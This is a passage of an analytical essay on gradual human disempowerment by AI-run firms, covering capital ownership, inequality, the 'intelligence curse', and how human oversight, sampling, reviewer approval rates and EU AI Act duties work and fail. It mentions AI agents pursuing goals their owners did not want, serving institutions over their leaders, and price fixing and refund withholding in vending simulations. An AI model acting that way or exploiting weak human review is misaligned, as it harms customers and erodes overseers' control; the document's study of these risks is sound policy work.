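Even widely held shares, which seem the safest case, may give people little control over a firm run by AI. Shareholders can vote out directors, but this works only if enough of them pay attention and can tell whether the software is serving them. Turnout in DAOs has been low, with votes on recent proposals typically amounting to about 4 percent of all tokens. Shareholders can also sell, but selling passes their votes to someone else and puts little pressure on a firm that grows from its own profits and doesn't need to raise money from investors.

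Wide ownership may also not last when wages are low. A household that sells its shares to pay for an operation could once have rebuilt its savings from a $60,000 wage. With a wage of $10,000 it probably can't, so it permanently loses the income and votes that came with the shares.

If five households own everything, people still control the firms, but very few people do. The other 95 households have lost their bargaining power as workers and most of their influence as customers. They can still vote for higher taxes, provided the five owners haven't bought too much influence over the government.

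A public fund can pay as much as equal shareholdings, but politicians decide how much of it reaches people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, which cut each resident's dividend to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote against the governor and earn wages, but people who lived entirely on such a dividend would be in a much weaker position.

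Firms with no human owner could keep all their profits and reinvest them. A 30 percent tax on those profits, shared equally among households, would raise each household's income from $10,000 to $67,000. But households would have no shares to vote, so they could not replace the software running the firms, and the tax would last only as long as the government could collect it. A government could also ban or dissolve such firms if it could find them and did not depend too much on their taxes.

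### Capital after full automation

Actual ownership is much closer to the five rich households than to equal shares. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. It also gives Gini coefficients, which are 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

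The essay starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich tend to pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. For example, someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As hammers become plentiful, the return on owning one falls and the wages of people who can use them rise, which limits inequality.

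If robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Extra capital no longer needs extra workers to be productive, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so a poorer family can't catch up by working harder. Small differences in returns then compound. If a rich family earns 10 percent a year, a poorer one earns 8 percent, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 2.5 in 50 years.

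Owning a house would not help much either, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or computers. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. The most valuable AI companies may also be private. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, which keeps many small investors out of fast-growing companies.

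Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Countries would have to cooperate, because investors can send new money wherever taxes are lowest. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, and investors redirect their profits to the one with lower taxes. If investments return 5 percent a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. If fully automated factories return 100 percent a year, it will take a year at most.

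The economist Brian Albrecht separates two claims in the essay, that labor's share of income will fall to zero and that only a capital tax could then contain inequality (Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). The second claim doesn't follow from the first. In the 100-household country, a public fund or equal shareholdings would keep incomes equal even if wages disappeared. Trammell and Patel suggest other measures, such as pooling small savers' money to get better returns and pressing fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. But any transfer large enough to create equal shareholdings would probably face the same political resistance as the tax.

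In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. The most important one here is that property rights survive. A share in a robot factory is worth something only while courts, police and the factory's software all recognize it.

In the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge doubts that owners would keep their power even if their property were safe. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize the argument, English landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs, and nobody had to take their land for this to happen. For example, if a family owns a tenth of a country's wealth and everyone else's wealth grows a hundredfold while the family's stays the same, its share falls to about 0.1 percent.

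This is a good argument against relying on old assets, but a weaker one against owning shares in the new firms. A landowner who had put enough money into railways and cotton mills could have kept up. The main question is whether ordinary people could buy into the fastest-growing firms early enough, and many have no savings to invest.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that humans would still be in charge but would no longer need everyone else. They compare AI to oil. Some governments funded by oil have little reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, because the money doesn't depend on the citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to face the same incentive.

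Oil states are the closest real example of governments that can do without their people's work, but they don't all support the same conclusion. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI models process, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are much richer than Venezuela. Saudi citizens receive substantial public services but have almost no vote over who governs them. Saudi Arabia is therefore better evidence that people can have income without political control than that most people would become poor.

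Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves around 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it has stayed one while building a huge public investment fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the government, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need them for any of these.

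Both papers recommend acting early. *Position* argues for passing a token tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, and Drago and Laine want to spread AI's benefits widely and strengthen democracy. Acting early makes sense because people have the most bargaining power while firms and governments still depend on them.

Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose A-corps, human-owned companies run by AI agents, and expect critics to object that these would hasten gradual disempowerment. They reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere, and without A-corps they may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps with less harm to the economy than taxes on people cause, because taxes may not lead AI agents to choose leisure over work.

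Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only as it built up a good record, or require varied training methods so that agents didn't all share the same goals. These are sensible policies, and a registered company with a known owner is easier to tax than an untraceable agent. But the reply relies on governments continuing to answer to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Arbel and colleagues' comparison shows that A-corps might be better than the alternatives, but people could still lose control.

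### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In his critique, Davidson accepts that AI could leave most people with little power. He doubts it would do this to everyone unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their owners did not want. If AI agents earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. An owner can compete by letting agents make as much money as possible without supervision, while keeping the profits herself. Even if agents earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

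Kulveit replied that income collected in someone's name may add little to that person's power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit also argued that people who live on investments depend more than workers do on the state to protect their property. Another reply gave the example of a pensioner who loses his pension and, unlike a worker who loses her savings, may not be able to earn a living.

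Davidson's other argument is that aligned agents would warn their owners. A small number of people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would see that they were losing power, and they are few enough to make a deal to stop it. Davidson also expects gradual problems to leave more time for a response than a coup would. He guesses that scenarios where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

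Kulveit disputes that a few dozen people really control such institutions. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the organization as much as they direct it. An agent built to serve a ministry may put the ministry's interests above the minister's. Leaders may also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as lifelong wealth in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.

An imagined contest from the same debate shows where the two sides differ. Two teams each have a powerful AI system. One asks its AI to gain as much power as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same thing, but requires that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, this condition puts the second team at a disadvantage, and the survivors may no longer be in charge of their own AI.

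How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap, since a firm that gives up only a little growth to keep people in charge can survive for a long time. Davidson's argument is stronger if checking agents takes little time or money, and Kulveit's is stronger if checking them slows every important decision.

David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, said in an interview with Wiblin that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. The comparison is imperfect because many kings did not lose power gradually or quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and later British kings gave up power knowing what had happened to him. This history is better evidence that people can keep a title after losing power than that they won't notice losing it.

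Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. A well-aligned system might govern a company more honestly and competently than its human board, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake. This is a reasonable objection to treating every delegation as a loss, but people would still need a way to check whether the system was as well aligned as it seemed, and to take the decisions back if it was not.

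### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks the gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that would slow it down. Workers who lose their jobs may organize, and politicians may compete for their votes. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control could likewise provoke strikes or bans long before AI runs most companies.

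Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competition to wear it down. Conflict could also make things worse. For example, a government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to be less certain about the outcome, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

Resistance would probably be most effective early, while workers can still stop production by striking. Trammell and Patel point to the ability to cause destruction as another source of power, one that might last longer. People who can do serious damage may be able to demand a say even if nobody needs their work. This threat would be a dangerous basis for democracy, and a government with a robot army might be able to suppress them.

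### What the evidence can show so far

Labor-market studies can test an early step in the argument, whether firms are starting to need people less. The results from 2026 are mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

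A job is "exposed" if AI could do much of its work, but an employer may have cut such a job for other reasons, such as weak sales. The American and French results suggest that AI may be making it harder for young people to start some careers, but they are far from showing that economies no longer need human labor.

Even much clearer results would be weak evidence about control, because a country could lose many jobs and still keep firm control of its companies through law and ownership. Good wages would not rule out trouble later either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. This pattern is a warning, but it is also a weakness of the hypothesis, because it makes early evidence against the hypothesis hard to find.

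Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These would be much more informative than job counts. The closest existing figure may be British regulators' finding that 2 percent of financial firms' AI uses were fully autonomous in 2024, but that figure is already old.

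*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still affect many people when the number of users is very large. The study looked for potential harm in the text and could not follow what people did afterwards.

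The study calls this situational disempowerment and distinguishes it from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected if teams of people and AI produced work that departed from what the people valued, but did it more cheaply than people alone. Competition would then spread that work through the economy. So far this is a hypothesis about how private influence could become economic influence, and it can't be tested with the conversations.

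### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The dispute began on November 25, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, let such systems take over decisions. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

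Amodei rejected the account the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

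Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the rivals' slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

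Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car but less clear for a company. Setting the price of a drug and deciding who gets a mortgage are business tasks, but a firm that does either for millions of people has power over their lives. If AI agents did most such tasks, they could shape much of society even though nobody had agreed to be governed by them.

The executives were mainly arguing about a deliberate handover, which they all say they oppose. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a decision if many customers each find it worthwhile to delegate a little more. Anthropic itself said Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei has also suggested that society may need to limit AI's ability to improve itself, which is more specific than a promise to keep people in charge.

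## Which forms of human oversight could work

A promise to keep people in charge of an AI-operated firm means little unless someone specifies what those people can see and stop. They can't check every decision such a firm makes, and experiments suggest that reviewers often approve mistakes when they try. Oversight is more likely to work if people set hard limits in advance, reserve for themselves the few decisions that could do lasting damage, and check a sample of the rest.

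### Where a safeguard can act

Safeguards can act inside the firm, at the companies that supply it, or through public law.

| Level | Safeguard | Who acts, and on what information | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Spending cap | Payment software, on the amount | Before the payment | It ignores harm to outsiders |
| Firm | Reserved decision | A manager, on the agent's proposal | Minutes to days | The manager approves out of habit |
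| Firm | Audit | An auditor, on the firm's records | Weeks to a year | It finds harm only afterwards |
| Supplier | Frozen account | A bank or payment company, on payments and complaints | Seconds to days | It can ruin an innocent firm |
| Supplier | Suspended hosting | A hosting company, on complaints and court orders | Hours to days | The host knows little about the business |
| Supplier | Withdrawn model | A model provider, on the requests it receives | Seconds to days | The provider can't see what the firm does offline |
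| Public law | License | A regulator, on an application | Months, before the firm opens | The firm changes after approval |
| Public law | Sector ban | A legislature, then inspectors | Years to pass | Inspectors can't tell who made a decision |
| Public law | Inspection | Officials, on records and interviews | Weeks to months | There are too few inspectors or records |
| Public law | Forced dissolution | A court or company registry, on legal breaches | Months to years | The software keeps running |

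The quickest safeguards usually rely on the least information. A payment company can refuse a $5,000 payment for heaters within a second, but it doesn't know whether the heaters are safe. An inspector could find out that the supplier has no safety certificate, but perhaps not until months after a heater has caused the first fire.

The levels also depend on one another. If a court dissolves a company, its software may keep taking orders until a bank, a host or a model provider cuts it off. The court that ruled against Ooki, the DAO that ran an unregistered trading platform, therefore needed web hosts and domain registrars to help enforce its order. These suppliers need someone to tell them what is wrong, because each sees only its own part of the business.

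### What it takes to review 10,000 decisions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for a human overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results.

Suppose an AI-operated retailer makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. Checking each day's decisions takes 500 hours, which is full-time work for about 63 people. At $40 an hour, this costs $20,000 a day. Checking a random 1 percent takes five hours and costs $200.

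The smaller sample has only a 1 percent chance of including any one harmful decision. It does much better with a fault that keeps recurring. If reviewers check a share *p* of all decisions and the fault occurs *n* times, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault that occurs 100 times, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At 100 occurrences a day, it rises to about 95 percent after three days.

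On average, a fault occurs about 100 times before it turns up in a 1 percent sample. That delay is tolerable if the agent is overcharging customers by $2, since the firm can refund them all. But the sample will probably miss a single decision to sell a heater that burns down a house. Even if the sample includes that decision, the review prevents the fire only if the firm waits for the result before shipping.

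One-off harms therefore call for reserved decisions. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 decisions involve a new supplier, a dismissal or a payment above $10,000. A person can check all 50 in two and a half hours. If the firm has only five hours of review time in total, it can check just 50 of the other decisions, and the chance of spotting a fault that occurs 100 times among them falls from 63 to about 40 percent. This seems a good trade for most firms, because a small fault that repeats will probably come up again the next day. But someone has to know in advance which decisions are dangerous, which is hard because a harmful decision can look routine.

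### Do reviewers correct the software or just approve it?

The 63 percent figure assumes that reviewers recognize the fault whenever they see it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the number an AI had supposedly taken from each table was correct.

Participants caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as confused digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what to count. In a shop, a simple slip might be an order for 1,200 eggs instead of 120, while a harder error might be a price that only a competition lawyer would recognize as part of a cartel. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who were skeptical of AI did better than those who liked it. Participants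 flagged fewer errors when they had to enter the right figure themselves, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so they were no less accurate overall.

People also pay less attention as they review more requests. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A program that reviewed the same commands blocked 89 percent.

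Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used these results to justify making automated review the default, but the gap is very large. Automated review is probably the better choice for routine commands, but it still let through more than a hundred dangerous ones, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent it checks. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. People seem to read a plan more carefully than repeated requests to carry it out, so it may work better to ask them to approve policies and budgets instead of single steps.

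Professionals can be just as deferential. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Similarly, participants in a University of Washington experiment chose three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

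Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they did not. In all four, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks. A shop owner who loses her own money on a bad order may well be more careful than a participant paid a few dollars.

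Combining the catch rates with a 1 percent sample shows how much they matter.

| Share of faults the reviewer recognizes | Chance of catching a one-off fault | Chance of catching a fault that occurs 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 63% |
| 82% (simple slips, Beck and colleagues) | 0.8% | 56% |
| 31% (errors about the rules, Beck and colleagues) | 0.3% | 27% |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands, Hyrax) | 0.1% | 13% |

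These figures may still be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each review were an independent chance to catch the fault. A reviewer who doesn't understand a rule will probably miss the same error every time. Rotating reviewers would help, since the next person might know the rule.

### Making review more reliable

A better display of the agent's work may not be enough to make human oversight reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. One participant ended up with the wrong pizza order after believing the agent's log, which listed three items when only two were in the cart. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the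 agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were also confident while missing hidden defects.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how many errors reviewers miss by mixing known mistakes into the decisions they see and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 30 percent. If they also find three real errors, the sample probably contained about ten real errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

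The same paper suggests a maximum number of approvals per hour for each reviewer. If the agents needed more approvals than that, the firm would slow them down or add staff. The paper also proposes giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions, because someone who can only approve has little control. People would keep making some decisions themselves so that they don't lose the skill.

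*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this loss of skill is the central problem. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The paper recommends rotating overseers, training them to notice fatigue, and adding pauses that make them think. The decline in blocked commands over a session supports the paper's point about attention, but only studies lasting months or years could show whether people permanently lose the ability to judge.

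### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight, which applies to AI systems whose uses the law classes as "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control.

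The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and tell the authorities. Employers must also inform affected workers before using it.

Under the law, oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, but a person does not have to approve every decision. To address the risk that people trust a system too much, the law mainly says that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of this tendency. The experiments suggest that awareness alone would not help much.

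These duties do not apply yet. After amendments in 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the law, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The annex rules were originally due in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

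Most of an AI-operated firm's ordinary decisions fall outside the duty. *Annex III* covers hiring, promotion, dismissal, worker monitoring, credit scores for individuals, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not list ordinary pricing, purchasing or business strategy. If Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, chose which baristas to hire or dismiss, the duty would probably apply to those decisions from December 2027, but it would not apply to an order for 120 eggs.

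Most of the misconduct in the vending simulations would fall outside it too, because fixing the price of water or withholding a refund is not one of the decisions on the list. Competition and consumer law still apply to the firm, but they don't require a person to monitor the agent.

The duty may be fairly hard to avoid for systems within its scope. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat several linked AI agents as one system. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that adding a human reviewer would not take a system off the high-risk list. But a developer can in some cases declare its own system not high-risk, so the duty still depends partly on honest self-assessment.

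### Identifiers and spending limits

An identifier lets a business check which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes a system much like the certificates in the A-corp proposal, but one that also records an agent's reputation. For example, a marketplace could give an agent a signed credential proving it has completed 500 sales, and a buyer would decide whether to trust the marketplace. If the agent broke the rules, a regulator could have its credentials revoked. The law could also ban trade with unregistered agents.

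Some of the suggested identifiers are disposable and need no registration, while others are built to resist censorship. Both features protect privacy, but they make it harder to find an owner or shut out a harmful agent. The A-corp proposal avoids this problem with a public registry of owners. Even a perfect identifier only shows who owns an agent, and doesn't stop the agent from selling a dangerous heater.

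Spending limits work without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. If an agent can spend at most $2,000 a day and nobody notices a fault for ten days, the firm loses at most $20,000. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. Knight Capital's limit failed because it could not block orders. Spending limits do little to protect outsiders; compulsory insurance protects them better.

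Payment limits are the most widely used of these tools. Businesses have long been able to cap spending on company cards. In September 2025, the payment company Stripe introduced tokens that let an AI agent spend up to a set amount with one seller for a limited time. The same month, Google and a group of payment companies published a protocol that lets sellers verify an instruction signed by the user, such as "buy two tickets for up to $200".

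Methods for identifying AI agents are less developed. In October 2025 the card network Visa introduced a way for online shops to recognize approved shopping agents. Such schemes are voluntary and mainly serve agents that shop for consumers. No country appears to require AI agents in general to register.

### Keeping agent markets partly separate

Tomašev and colleagues also propose keeping some trade between AI agents partly separate from the human economy, in what they call a sandbox. A sandbox can arise by design or by accident, and the more permeable its boundary, the more easily trouble inside can spread outside. They expect that, without intervention, a large and very permeable agent economy will develop by accident.

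Giving the agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money would make the boundary less permeable. Suppose AI-operated firms trade data and computing time in credits and can together convert at most $100,000 worth into dollars each day. If a chain reaction wiped out $10 million in credits within an hour, agents trying to cash out could move only $100,000 out that day. Officials would have time to work out what had happened, as traders do when a circuit breaker pauses trading on a stock exchange.

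The firms holding the credits would still be poorer, and some might be unable to pay their staff or suppliers in dollars. A limit on conversion doesn't stop losses from spreading through bankruptcies. Losses could also spread through AI-operated firms, which would be active in both economies, just as the flash crash spread from futures to shares through traders active in both markets.

The proposal suits agents that trade mostly with one another, such as those buying computing time, but it works much less well for a shop or café, whose customers are all outside the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless, and that no single company or government can control how permeable the boundary is. Everyone who trades across it would have to cooperate, although each could profit from an exception.

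One proposal is to give every user the same amount of the agents' currency to bid for shared resources, so that rich people's agents could not simply outbid everyone else's. More capable agents might still bid more cleverly. No agent market of this kind appears to be operating at large scale. The "regulatory sandboxes" that EU countries are due to set up by August 2027 are supervised programs in which companies test AI systems, not agent markets.

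### What officials can see and stop

Only the state, through public law, can act against a firm whose owners and suppliers are all satisfied with it. Officials already have most of the necessary powers. They license banks and pharmacies, and American states routinely dissolve companies that stop filing reports or paying fees. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but running a company is not one of them.

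The main thing officials lack is information. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for any mention of AI risks. They estimate that 62 percent of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge none. The AI Act does not require companies to report publicly on the risks they face or create. A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be managing it, but outsiders have little information with which to tell.

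Compulsory reporting could help. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. A similar rule for AI could require firms to publish what share of their major decisions AI agents make, who can stop the agents, and how often anyone has done so.

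A sector ban or licensing requirement is easiest to enforce in businesses that inspectors already visit, such as banks and pharmacies. Elsewhere, an official might find a human director who signs whatever the software produces. Inspectors could ask that director to explain a recent decision or to switch off the agent in front of them. Delaware's planned trial of AI-managed companies would require applicants only to swear that they can terminate the agent.

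### What oversight costs

The most obvious drawback of oversight is lost efficiency. At the retailer, full review costs $20,000 a day and a 1 percent sample costs $200, so the expense depends far more on the method than on whether there is any oversight. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25 percent more code changes. Some of that gap may exist because more productive teams adopted it sooner.

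The cost of human review also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two AI systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same reliability. At 10,000 decisions a day, that difference would add 48 hours of review, or $1,920, each day. An owner who compared only accuracy and price could easily choose the system that is more expensive to oversee.

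Strict rules might also drive firms abroad. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only postponed the problem. The AI Act reduces the incentive to leave by covering foreign companies whose systems' output affects people in the EU. A firm that moved would still have to follow the rules for its European customers. But it could serve everyone else more cheaply from abroad, and a start-up might never open in Europe.

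The most serious drawback of these safeguards may be the power they would give officials. If every firm needed a registered agent, a revocable credential and a payment account the government could freeze, an official could close almost any business within minutes. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze, without court orders, the accounts of people involved in truckers' protests. In 2024, long after the accounts had been unfrozen, a federal judge ruled that the government had been wrong to invoke those powers.

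This is a good reason to limit emergency powers, but a weaker objection to oversight inside firms, because that gives officials little new authority. A law could let a regulator freeze an AI-operated firm's payments for 72 hours and require a judge's approval to extend the freeze. Three days would be enough to stop a fault like Knight Capital's, which lasted 45 minutes, and a wrongly accused shop could probably survive the interruption.
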